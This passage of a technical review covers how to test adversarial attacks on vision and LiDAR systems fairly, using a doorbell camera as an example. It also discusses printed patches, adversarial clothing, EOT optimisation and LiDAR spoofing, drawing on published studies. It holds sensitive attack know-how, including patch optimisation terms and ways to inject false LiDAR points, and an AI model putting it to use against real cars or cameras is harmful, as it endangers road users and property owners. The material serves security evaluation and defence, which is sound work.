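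A tester should measure computing time separately for preparation and for the attack itself. A thief in a printed coat does all the computing beforehand. The Carlini-Wagner attack looked impractical beside AI-GAN because it took three hours per thousand images, but that is about 11 seconds per image, which is fast enough for someone with a week to prepare. Only an attacker who has to respond to each frame as the camera takes it faces a deadline, which for this doorbell is a tenth of a second. AI-GAN's speed could help there, as could PGD's 0.7 milliseconds per image, although an average over a thousand images may hide a longer delay for a single one. A live attack that would arrive too late may look feasible if the tester ignores the deadline, but applying the deadline to a printed coat will make the search miss stronger patterns that the thief had time to find.

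### What has to happen on the porch

The attacker's goal determines which wrong outputs count as successes. Suppose the detector distinguishes adults, children and animals, and the doorbell sends an alert for any person. An attack changes the detector's output for an adult thief in 400 of 1,000 frames. The output becomes "child" in 250 frames and "animal" or no detection in 150. The untargeted success rate is 40%, but only 15% of the frames help the thief by preventing an alert. If the tester ran a targeted attack and accepted only "animal", the rate would be lower still, and would leave out frames in which the detector missed the thief entirely. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware detectors, whose makers may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

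Guesmi and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that an attacker controls the objects and surroundings in front of a sensor, but not the sensor or its data. The tester should therefore define the perturbation set as things a person can wear, carry or put up, and measure the attack's success on the camera's images of them.

The fairness of a test also depends on what the attacker starts from and may change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five kinds of freedom. The tightest rule gives the attacker an existing input and allows only changes that no human could detect. The second allows visible changes that preserve the input's content, as when someone streams a boxing match illegally and crops the picture to avoid detection. The third and fourth let the attacker create an input from scratch, but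 the third requires it to look unsuspicious and the fourth requires it to carry certain content, such as an advertisement in spam. The fifth allows any input. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need undetectable changes, and found no compelling example.

A model can do well under one of these rules and fail completely under another. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the defended MNIST model from Mądry's group, which had withstood many attacks within its small per-pixel limit. They altered only the image background, leaving the digit readable, and the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and found an error after a median of six queries.

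An attack is persistent if it succeeds over a whole encounter, across the distances, angles and lighting that occur in it. A five-second visit to the porch gives the doorbell 50 frames. If a coat hides the thief in 95% of frames and the failures are independent, it hides him for the whole visit only 7.7% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If the same frames always fail together, the figure could be as high as 95%. The per-frame success rate is the same in both cases, so the tester has to measure success per visit. Similarly, a pattern that produces a false person in 5% of independent frames would trigger an alert in 92% of five-second visits.

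Persistence also matters over longer periods. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can train a new model on examples of the attack. A coat that works this month may fail after the next software update, so a single day of testing may make the attack look more durable than it is.

Synchronisation is how closely an attack's signal must be timed to the sensor. A coat needs no timing, but a flash of light has to coincide with a frame. Suppose the flash lasts 20 milliseconds and the doorbell takes a very brief exposure every 100 milliseconds. A flash at a random moment will coincide with an exposure about one time in five. A digital test adds the pattern to the right frame every time, so it would count all five flashes as hits. The tester can measure the effect by starting the attack at random moments and recording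 how success changes with the timing error. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a related problem in an attack on network traffic, where the attacker must alter live traffic without knowing which packets will come next.

### Who is watching, and what it costs

Image researchers often treat an attack as invisible if it keeps the change to the image below a small numerical limit. Gilmer and colleagues note that this is a poor substitute for invisibility, because moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable to a person but usually counts as a large change. It is better to stage the attack in front of people who don't know about the test and count how many notice something odd.

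The importance of hiding an attack depends on who is present. If guards watch an entrance with a face-recognition camera, an intruder's disguise must convince them too, so glasses that fool only the software are a bad choice. Without guards, any disguise that fools the software will work. Disguising a voice command as an advertisement makes sense only if someone is in the room and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. A tester who requires attacks to be hidden when nobody is watching will exclude the easiest ones and make the device look safer than it is. Ignoring guards who are present makes the device look less safe, because the test then includes attacks they would notice.

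The cost of an attack includes equipment, working hours, expertise and failed designs. Of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% did not mention economics, and those that measured costs often left out human effort. In a public discussion they quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, told them that computing an adversarial example is cheap, but building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature is expensive.

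Testers also need to compare what an attack requires with what the simplest alternative requires. Gilmer and colleagues observe that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), unsophisticated attacks are more probable than computed ones and just as hard to defend against. A study that reports only the computed attack may therefore exaggerate how important machine learning is to the attacker and overlook an easier attack.

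Access to the site is separate from knowledge of the model, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* treats physical proximity as its own dimension. The tester should record how close the attacker gets, for how long and how often. Someone testing a coat on their own porch can measure the camera's height, watch the alerts and adjust the pattern between attempts. A thief who comes once has none of these advantages, but a neighbour might have some.

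The table sets out two specifications for the doorbell. The unfair one is unfair only as an estimate of what the thief could do.

| Property | Unfair specification | Fair specification |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The detector and its prepared input frames | Whatever the tester can learn from a shop-bought copy |
| Queries | Unlimited, with all scores | Two weeks with the copy, seeing only the alerts |
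| Computing time | A new search for each frame | Any amount beforehand, none on the porch |
| Goal | Any wrong label | No alert |
| Physical changes | Up to 8/255 on every pixel | Clothing and objects that a person can carry |
| Persistence | One frame per attempt | One whole visit per attempt, by day and night |
| Synchronisation | Pattern aligned with each frame | Visit starts at a random moment |
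| Visibility | No visible change to the image | Nothing that would make a passer-by stop and look |
| Cost | Not counted | $100 and two weeks' work, including failed designs |
| Site access | Repeated adjustment in front of the target | One visit, after a look from the street |

Under the unfair specification, the tester might fool the detector in 90% of frames, which would say little about parcels. Under the fair one, the tester could stage 100 visits in ordinary clothes, 100 in a printed coat and 100 behind an open umbrella. Suppose that no alert arrives in 4, 30 and 35 of them respectively. The coat clearly works, but the umbrella works about as well and requires no computing. The manufacturer would do better to improve detection of partly hidden people than to defend against printed patterns alone. (Later sections return to how many trials such comparisons need.)

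The visits in ordinary clothes matter because they measure how often what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack" succeeds. In this attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes the system makes an error. A defence that raises the miss rate on unmodified inputs makes this attack more effective, even if it improves robust accuracy.

### Strong attackers or realistic ones

Carlini and colleagues prefer strong attackers because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep something secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because an attacker can work it out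 by subtraction.

Keeping the doorbell's detector secret would also be a poor defence. To replace the detector, the manufacturer would have to train a new model and update every camera, and anyone with a copy could train a surrogate to imitate its responses. Carlini and colleagues go further. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and consider withstanding such attackers a bare minimum.

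Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to the choice of perturbation set. They examined the scenarios that researchers commonly used to justify defences against small changes, including road signs, malware and face recognition, and concluded that real attackers would have easier options in each. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines, for example, gains nothing from a number plate that only software misreads, because a person can review the photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the small-change limit as a toy problem in 2014 because it was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the solutions had not carried over by 2018.

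Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also ran the study of 4,600 uncertain phishing samples. They concluded from it that attackers prefer easy methods to computed ones, though they concede that they cannot prove how any particular page was made.

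The phishing study's uncertain samples also exclude any attack that made the detector confidently accept a phishing page, and the Carlini-Wagner attack can produce such errors. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but not that computed attacks are rare. A database of reported failures has a similar problem, because it omits evasions that went unnoticed.

Those who favor testing with strong attackers can also reply that gradients are only one way to search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, while otherwise following the same strategy. The paper assumes this rather than testing it, and it finds that gradients are good at identifying the changes that matter, so random search would probably take more attempts. Carlini and colleagues concede that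 people who attack road signs may have little financial motive. Their position still holds if the purpose of a test is to measure the worst case, but not if the purpose is to predict crime.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume attackers with perfect knowledge, but they want companies to build a defence only if the risk justifies the expense. To estimate that risk, a designer would compare the attacker's likely benefit and cost to judge how likely an attack is, then combine that likelihood with the potential damage. They argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge deserve study even if those defences violate Kerckhoffs' principle, because such attackers are a likely threat. They also warn against assuming a weak attacker who uses a sophisticated method when a simpler one would achieve the same goal.

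Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both the 2018 paper and the 2019 guidelines, offers a way to weigh the two positions. In a dissenting passage of the 2018 paper, he argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Suppose that a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by a points and raises accuracy under attack by r points, and that a share p of inputs comes from attackers. The defence makes fewer errors overall if

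p × r > (1 − p) × a, or equivalently p > a / (a + r).

If a defence lowers accuracy by 5 points on clean inputs and raises it by 45 points on attacked inputs, it improves overall accuracy only when attackers supply more than 10% of the inputs. In an example that the paper reproduces from earlier work, the threshold for one defended model was 7.1%. Another defended model was more robust than the undefended one, but it was not the best choice at any share of attacked inputs.

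Thieves in printed coats would be a tiny share of visitors at the doorbell. If they were one in 10,000, the defence that loses 5 points and gains 45 would be worthwhile only if missing one of them were about 1,100 times as bad as missing an ordinary visitor. A car maker might accept a ratio like that when a miss could cause a crash, but a doorbell maker probably would not when a miss could let someone steal a parcel.

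Later work supports parts of both positions. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people working with AI in industry. They found that all six of the most studied types of attack were relevant in practice, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that many threats do not justify making a model robust, because attacks are unlikely or other protections work better, though some threats do. In their 2023 preprint, they question many supposedly real-world attacks because success would not have served a real attacker's goals, or because academics carried them out and nobody else had an obvious reason to. Carlini (2021), who led the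 work on the 2019 guidelines, also moved towards realism in a talk, urging researchers to attack real systems and look for assumptions that hold in practice but that few have studied.

For a device on public sale, the best compromise is to assume that the attacker knows a lot about the model but to hold the attack to realistic physical limits. One expert can extract the model and sell coats printed with an adversarial pattern to thieves who have no technical knowledge, and the cost per thief falls with every coat sold. But every buyer still has to stand in front of the camera, in whatever light there is, and stay hidden for the whole visit.

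### Standards and regulation

Official frameworks leave the tester to specify much of the attack. According to *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), a report by the US standards institute NIST divides evasion attacks into white-box and black-box, depending on the threat model. That division covers the attacker's knowledge and queries, but a device test also needs rules for timing, viewpoint and access to the site.

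Tekeste and colleagues compare technical research with frameworks including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI standard. They distinguish robustness, a property of the model, from safety, a property of the system, and governance, a property of the organisation. Regulations and standards belong to governance. In their account, these require organisations to validate and enforce robustness and safety, but give no direct technical assurance. A certificate of compliance is therefore of little use to a buyer concerned about parcel thieves unless it comes with the threat model used in testing.

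Safety certification may not involve an attacker. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists robustness among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning but leaves cybersecurity out of scope.

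## Printed patches and altered signs in front of a camera

When an attacker wears a printed adversarial pattern on a coat or puts one on a stop sign with stickers, the classifier receives a camera image of the printed pattern. Each stage between the original design and that image changes the pattern.

### From the printer to the classifier

A printer mixes a few inks and cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, so some parts of the pattern print in the wrong colour. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues design stickers for the edges of road signs. They penalise colour values outside the range 32 to 223 (on a scale of 0 to 255) because printers are least accurate at the extremes.

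A camera captures less detail on a sign as the distance between them grows. Suppose a camera takes images 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. A stop sign 75 centimetres across then spans about 125 pixels at 10 metres and 31 pixels at 40 metres. If the software shrinks the image to 416 pixels across, a common size in research, the sign spans about 27 pixels at 10 metres and 7 at 40 metres. In the smaller image, a detail one centimetre wide covers about a third of a pixel at 10 metres, so it blends into its surroundings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* that fine, noisy patterns are also prone to aliasing, in which sampling turns detail too small to record into false, coarser patterns.

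The viewing angle changes the apparent shape of a print. A flat sign seen from 60 degrees to the side appears half as wide, and a coat also folds and hides part of its pattern. Sunlight changes brightness and colour, shadows cover part of the print, and a glossy surface reflects the sky. The camera sets its exposure for the whole scene, so the same print can look darker against a bright background. The lens adds blur, and software in the camera then reconstructs colours, reduces noise, sharpens edges and often compresses the result.

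A perturbation of a few brightness steps per pixel rarely works after it has been printed and captured by a camera. Physical attacks therefore usually make large changes to a small area, and their designers try to make those changes work across many possible pictures.

### Averaging over many views

The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018). Instead of attacking one image, the tester attacks the average over random changes that imitate the physical world. With the two usual extra terms, an untargeted attack on a classifier solves

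minimise over p: E_T[ z_y(T(x_p)) ] + λ_s · S(p) + λ_c · C(p)

Here p is the patch, x_p is the image with the patch in place, and T is a random transformation. E_T is the average over those transformations, and z_y is the logit for the correct label. S is a smoothness term called total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

S(p) = Σ |p(i+1, j) − p(i, j)| + |p(i, j+1) − p(i, j)|

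The non-printability score C grows with the distance between each pixel's colour and the colours the printer can produce. The weights λ_s and λ_c set the importance of the two terms.

The tester cannot average over every possible transformation, so they sample a few at each step. Ji and colleagues use four. Each has a random rotation of up to 15 degrees either way and changes of up to 10% in size, 20% in brightness and 10% in contrast. The tester runs all four versions through the classifier and averages the gradients.

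For example, one red value in the patch might be 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradients of the correct label's logit under the four transformations are 0.8, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.7, they average 0.5, and lowering the value should reduce the logit in most views. Three of the pixel's neighbours are darker and one is brighter, so with λ_s = 0.1 the smoothness term adds 0.2 to the gradient. The nearest printable value is 0.55, so with λ_c = 0.1 the colour term subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.6, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the value to 0.494. The tester updates every pixel the same way, draws four new transformations and repeats.

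Now suppose that another pixel has gradients of 2.0, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.9. An attack on the first view alone would change this pixel more than the other one. Their average is only −0.05, however, so EOT barely changes it. The method gives up changes that work very well in one view in favour of changes that work moderately well in many. (Ji and colleagues pass the gradient on to a neural network that draws the patch, but the averaging is the same.)

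In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) placed patches in computer reconstructions of real scenes to measure how much each component contributes. Without EOT, a patch rarely worked except near the view it was designed for. Stronger transformations widened the range of successful views up to a point, beyond which there was no consistent gain. Geometric changes contributed the most. Patches trained only on blur, noise and compression, or only on simulated camera effects, had success rates close to zero in most views.

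The colour term made almost no difference in their comparison, but this is weak evidence against it because they placed the patches in the reconstructions digitally, without any colour distortion from printing.

Evidence on the benefit of a smoothness term is mixed. Yuan and Zhang found a modest benefit. When Liu and colleagues removed the term from their vehicle camouflage, the attack's success rate in a simulator fell by 13 to 14 percentage points, perhaps because their camera positions extended to 40 metres, where fine detail disappears. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit on one detector, a small one on another and none on a third.

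### The dispute over moving cars

In 2016, it was not clear that any adversarial example could survive printing. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered photographs, photographed the prints with a phone and ran an image classifier on the results. The classifier still mislabeled many of them. Changes made with the single-step fast gradient sign method survived better than those made with iterative attacks, which were subtler and easier to destroy. Software cropped and straightened each picture before classification, so the experiment was a limited test of how distance and angle affect the attacks.

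Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that cars were a different case. They photographed altered stop signs from several distances and angles, and most of the alterations stopped working as the viewpoint changed. An approaching car sees a sign from many viewpoints, so they expected it to identify the sign correctly in most frames.

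Two groups soon published attacks designed for changing viewpoints, which those earlier attacks had not been designed to handle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used EOT to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labelled it a 45 speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames they tested.

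Lu and colleagues replied that these were attacks on classifiers, which receive a picture already cropped to the object. A car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, and two standard detectors still found the stickered signs. Eykholt's group then attacked the detector YOLOv2 and reported in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) that it missed a stickered stop sign in 63.5% of frames outdoors.

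A changing viewpoint defeats patches designed for a single view, as Yuan and Zhang's results without EOT confirm, but it does not protect a car in general. Lu and colleagues were also right to separate classifiers from detectors. A frame count cannot easily settle their argument about the majority of frames, because a car that remembers signs may need only one correct detection to defeat a hiding attack.

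### How RP2, SIB and FTE work

Three sign attacks appear repeatedly in later work, including tests on production cars, and each deals with the changing view in its own way.

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers with robust physical perturbations (RP2), an attack on classifiers. Its training images include computed transformations as well as real photographs of the sign in varied conditions, which capture effects that are hard to simulate. A mask restricts the changes to sticker-shaped areas. To place the mask, the researchers first run the attack on the whole sign, with a penalty that favours few changes, and find where the changes are concentrated.

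SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), attacks detectors. Its hiding attack disturbs the detector's internal features as well as its final output, and trains on objects in realistic surroundings. Its appearing attack nests one pattern inside another, one for long range and one for short, because a camera records different detail at each range.

FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022), focuses on the car's camera. It adds blur and reduced resolution to the usual transformations and selects which of the detector's many candidate boxes to attack. It has separate objectives for hiding a sign, creating one, and changing a sign's label to either a chosen wrong label or any wrong label. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison, blur and low resolution achieved almost nothing alone, which suggests that they help only in combination with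 geometric changes.

### Photographs, renderings and reconstructed scenes

The most direct way to test a patch is to print it and photograph it. APRICOT, a dataset by Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The photographs capture the effects of real printing, lighting and cameras. But testers can't vary the conditions in an existing photograph, so if a patch fails in one, they can't easily tell whether distance, angle or shade was responsible.

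REAP (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) digitally adds a patch to each of more than 14,000 road signs in street photographs, matching the sign's angle and lighting. This lets a tester compare many patches on the same signs. The scenes are real, but the patches are never printed or photographed, and each sign appears only from the original photograph's viewpoint. REAP found that patches were less dangerous than earlier work had suggested, and that success in simpler digital tests poorly predicted success in its own.

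Simulators provide much more control. Liu and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA with four lighting conditions, eight distances, six camera heights and 36 directions. Together these give 6,912 views at each location, far more than anyone could photograph by hand. But the streets, surfaces and light are all artificial, and may not match any place where the attacker would use the patch.

In AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang try to combine real scenes with this kind of control. They photograph a scene from many positions and convert the photographs into a three-dimensional model made of small, semi-transparent blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. They then attach the patch to an object's surface in the model and render it from new positions to find what they call an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed patch succeeds.

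To check the renderings, they printed targeted patches, attached them to seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder) and took about 305 photographs per object. They then rendered each scene from the same camera positions. For comparison, they used a simple overlay, which warps the flat patch and pastes it onto the image. The table gives each method's success rate against one image classifier, counting each image as one attempt.

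| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
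| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% agreement between AdvScene and the photographs, which is 100% minus the 0.70-point difference in the bottom row. This figure overstates the agreement because errors in opposite directions cancel out. By the same measure, the overlay scores 93.54%, even though it predicted nearly 60% success for close, steep views in which the real patch almost never worked. The unweighted average error over the eight rows is about 6 points for AdvScene and about 19 for the overlay, so AdvScene is clearly better but not nearly perfect. Equal success rates also don't guarantee that the two methods succeed on the same views.

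AdvScene is least accurate beyond 3 metres, where it overestimates success by 15 to 17 points. The overlay is closer to the photographs at that range, but it underestimates success. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, and they base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

The driving tests used two detectors and 28 scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, with patches placed on the road signs. The patches hid signs in favourable views, but the effect weakened quickly outside those views, and unevenly, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. A car is more than 3 metres from a sign for nearly all of its approach, and the photographic check used a classifier, not a detector. The driving results are therefore better evidence that a patch's success depends on the view than of how often it would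 hide a real sign.

For attacks that can succeed through an ordinary error, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it, a practice that deserves wider use.

### Digital and physical results from 2025 and 2026

Four recent studies tested printed patterns both digitally and on real objects. Their success rates cannot be compared because they measure different things.

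| Study | Digital result | Physical result | Objects and distances | Physical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 80–92% success at best on four classifiers | 78.3% on the classifier used to build the attack, 43.3–51.7% on three others | Signs on A4 paper at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | Clean prints, all classified correctly |
| Zhu and colleagues | Average precision of 28.3, against 50.5–56.3 with plain or random patches | Example pictures, no rate | Vehicles and people, print size and distances not stated | Example pictures without the patch |
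| Liu and colleagues | 76.8–82.1% success in a simulator | 65.7–72.8% success | One 1:18 model car, distances not stated | Examples without camouflage, no rate |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* | Average precision of 0.4–17.2 across nine defences | 64.8–98.4% success across nine defences | One outfit on two people, mainly at 4 m | No ordinary or random-pattern clothes reported |

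(Average precision is a detection score from 0 to 100. It falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones, so low values mean a strong attack.)

Ji and colleagues confined their pattern to a thin ring around the edge of each sign, usually covering less than 10% of the image, so that drivers could still see the number or symbol. Their digital test used 265 images from 53 classes of sign. For the physical test, they photographed the prints with a phone, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side, and cropped each picture before classification. Since all four models classified every clean print correctly, the errors on the altered prints are very likely due to the pattern.

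The loss from printing is probably larger than the six-point gap from the best digital result, which was 84.1% on the classifier used to build the attack. The printed examples were the ones that had transferred best between models, and those had probably all worked digitally. The angles also stayed within the 15 degrees used in training, so the test doesn't show what happens outside that range.

The test distances were short, even allowing for the small prints. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so a sign printed on it and viewed from 1.5 metres fills no more of the picture than a 75-centimetre sign at about 5.4 metres. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs around 15 metres to stop once the brakes are applied. Even within the tested range, the attacks succeeded less often as distance increased. Because the images were cropped, no detector had to find the sign.

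**Patches for driving scenes.** Zhu and colleagues designed a patch to attack two detectors together and placed it at the centre of each object in digital images. Their plain grey, white and random-noise patches serve as controls, because any patch covers part of the object. With the white patch, the most damaging control, average precision across three detectors was 50.5 on the COCO photograph collection. With the adversarial patch it was 28.3, so the pattern itself has a large effect.

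The evidence that the patch transfers is weaker. SSD is the only one of the three detectors that was not used to build it. The patch lowered SSD's precision to 32.1, compared with 37.5 for an older patch built against a single different detector. The physical test consists of pictures of printed patches indoors and outdoors. Zhu and colleagues describe the success rates as high but give no figures, so the pictures show only that the patch can work on real objects.

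Liu and colleagues optimised a camouflage pattern for the whole surface of a car against four surrogate detectors. An attempt succeeded if a detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. In the simulator, average success was 76.8% on the four surrogates, 82.1% on other convolutional networks (the classic design for image models) and 80.0% on other vision transformers (a newer design). On a model car, the rates were 65.7%, 72.8% and 70.6%. The researchers attribute the drop of about ten points mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

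A model car is easy to photograph from every side. At 1:18 scale, it appears the same size from 1 metre away as a full-sized car does from 18 metres. But a full-sized car would need 324 times as much printed film, with more seams and more uneven light. The lack of a failure rate for the model without camouflage is a bigger problem. A detector trained on real cars may be less reliable on a toy even without camouflage, and any resulting failures would count towards the 66–73%. Subtracting the plain model's failure rate, as Yuan and Zhang do, would have corrected for this.

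**Clothing.** Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked whether one outfit could defeat many defences. They had noticed that a defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the detector, protected well against a patch of the usual size but did not help against an adaptive patch 1.5 times as wide. Because clothes cover even more of a person, they optimised a pattern for a shirt and trousers against three versions of a detector: one undefended, one with FNC and one with adversarial training. They also shifted the pattern at random during optimisation, because a garment sits differently on each body.

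Two people, between 178 and 188 centimetres tall, turned in circles 4 metres from a camera. Each video frame counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the detector produced no sufficiently accurate box around the person with confidence above 50%. The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 128, which suggests 64 frames per wearer. Neighbouring frames of one person are very similar, so these frames provide much less evidence than 128 separate encounters would.

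The outfit succeeded in 96.1% of frames against the undefended detector and in 64.8% against adversarial training, the best of the nine defences. It worked best from the front, where success exceeded 80% against every defence, and usually worst from the side, where the camera sees less fabric. All four outfits in the study had exactly the same success rates against SAC and NAPGuard, two defences designed to detect patches, as against the undefended detector, so these defences apparently did nothing against a pattern that covers the whole body.

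The defences ranked differently against the real clothes than in digital tests. Jedi, which removes image regions with unusually complex texture, ranked first against this outfit in the digital tests but only fifth in the physical ones, with an attack success rate of 87.5%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think their digital rendering was not realistic enough and made Jedi look better than it was.

In the digital tests, the undefended detector still had an average precision of 88.5 on a random texture, so bold clothing alone does not explain the effect. But the same texture reduced the score to 48.5 when SAC was in place, so a defence can cause many misses by itself. The physical test did not include ordinary clothes, so there is no way to subtract those misses from the attack's success rate. This omission matters more at long range against the adversarially trained detector, which is known to be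 worse at finding small objects, than at 4 metres against the undefended one, which would normally find a person easily.

In the same study, the clothes' success depended heavily on which detector they were designed to fool. An outfit designed against the undefended detector fooled the adversarially trained one in only 5.5% of frames, but an outfit designed against the adversarially trained detector fooled it in 76.6%. Testing only the first outfit would have made adversarial training seem like a nearly complete defense.

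A newer defence from the same group has not yet had such a test with real clothes. The defence, described in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), splits each image into coarse and fine detail, blurs regions where the detail is unusually strong and passes the result to an adversarially trained detector. In digital tests with adaptive attacks, average precision stayed between 54.6 and 88.0 on the Faster R-CNN detector against two kinds of patch and two kinds of clothing, but fell to 31.8 on another detector, FCOS, against clothing with a camouflage pattern. The researchers argue that digital attacks are harder to stop than physical ones, because printing, light and distance weaken the pattern. That is plausible for a given attack, but Jedi's results show that a digital score can still be misleading.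 Their physical test uses videos that other researchers recorded for earlier attacks, so nobody in them wears clothes designed to get past the new defence.

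## False signals sent into sensors

Signal injection makes a sensor produce a false measurement without changing the object being measured. A car's sensor may report a wall where people nearby see an empty road. An adversarial patch, by contrast, changes the stop sign itself, and the camera measures the altered sign correctly. The perturbation set for signal injection therefore follows from the physics of the sensor (which signals it accepts, when it accepts them, and how a false signal combines with the true one) and has little to do with what an attacker can print or wear.

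If the injected data look exactly like a car, a classifier that reports a car is classifying its input correctly, and making it more robust would not help. The attacker needs a weakness in the classifier only when the attacker's hardware cannot produce a convincing copy. Early attacks on LiDAR, the laser sensor on most self-driving cars, depended on such a weakness, but some later ones did not.

### How LiDAR accepts a false echo

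A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse and times its reflection:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

An echo from an object 5 metres away arrives after about 33 nanoseconds. The sensor repeats this timing measurement at thousands of angles to build a point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions. An object detector then searches the point cloud for cars and people.

A LiDAR receiver responds to any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength that arrives during its measurement window, so a roadside laser can override the true echo. Because the LiDAR assigns each measurement to the direction in which it has just fired, a false pulse can only move a point nearer or farther along that line. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. To draw a shape, the attacker has to know when the LiDAR will fire in each direction and keep the laser aimed at a small receiver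 that may be moving.

An appearing attack arranges false points into the shape of an object, and a hiding attack scatters or shifts the points of a real one.

### A fake car made of 60 points

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested their equipment on a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR with 16 lasers, before attacking a detector. From more than 10 metres away, they could inject about 100 points across 8 degrees, about 60 of them reliably.

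The researchers first injected points without considering how the detector worked. They replayed recorded attacks, tried 100 directions around the car and tested 100 random patterns of 160 points each. None of these produced a false obstacle in the Baidu Apollo driving software. With white-box access to the detector, they then searched for better arrangements of the points. Optimisation alone created a false obstacle about 5 metres ahead in only 30% of cases because the search often got stuck. Combining it with sampling from many starting positions raised the success rate to about 75%.

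The laser measurements came from a stationary sensor indoors, and Cao and colleagues merged the false points into road data recorded in California. The 75% result therefore comes from a digital test, though its perturbation set was based on real hardware.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) traced the success of 60-point attacks to occlusion. A car partly hidden behind another returns only a few points, so detectors learn to accept sparse patterns, even on open road where nothing could be hiding the rest of the car. Sun and colleagues copied the patterns of partly hidden cars and placed them 5 to 8 metres ahead, where a real car returns about 2,000 points. The attack used 60 points and no knowledge of the models, and it succeeded about 80% of the time on three detectors in tests using around 15,000 recorded point clouds. By contrast,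 20 patterns optimised against one detector with the earlier method all failed on the other two.

The same explanation led to a defence based on the fact that laser beams should not pass through a solid car and hit things behind it. A check called CARLO looks for empty space inside the detected box and for points behind it, which cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%. A redesigned detector, SVF, cut it to 2.3%. Both results assume that the attacker can inject at most 200 points within 10 degrees.

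### Better lasers and newer sensors

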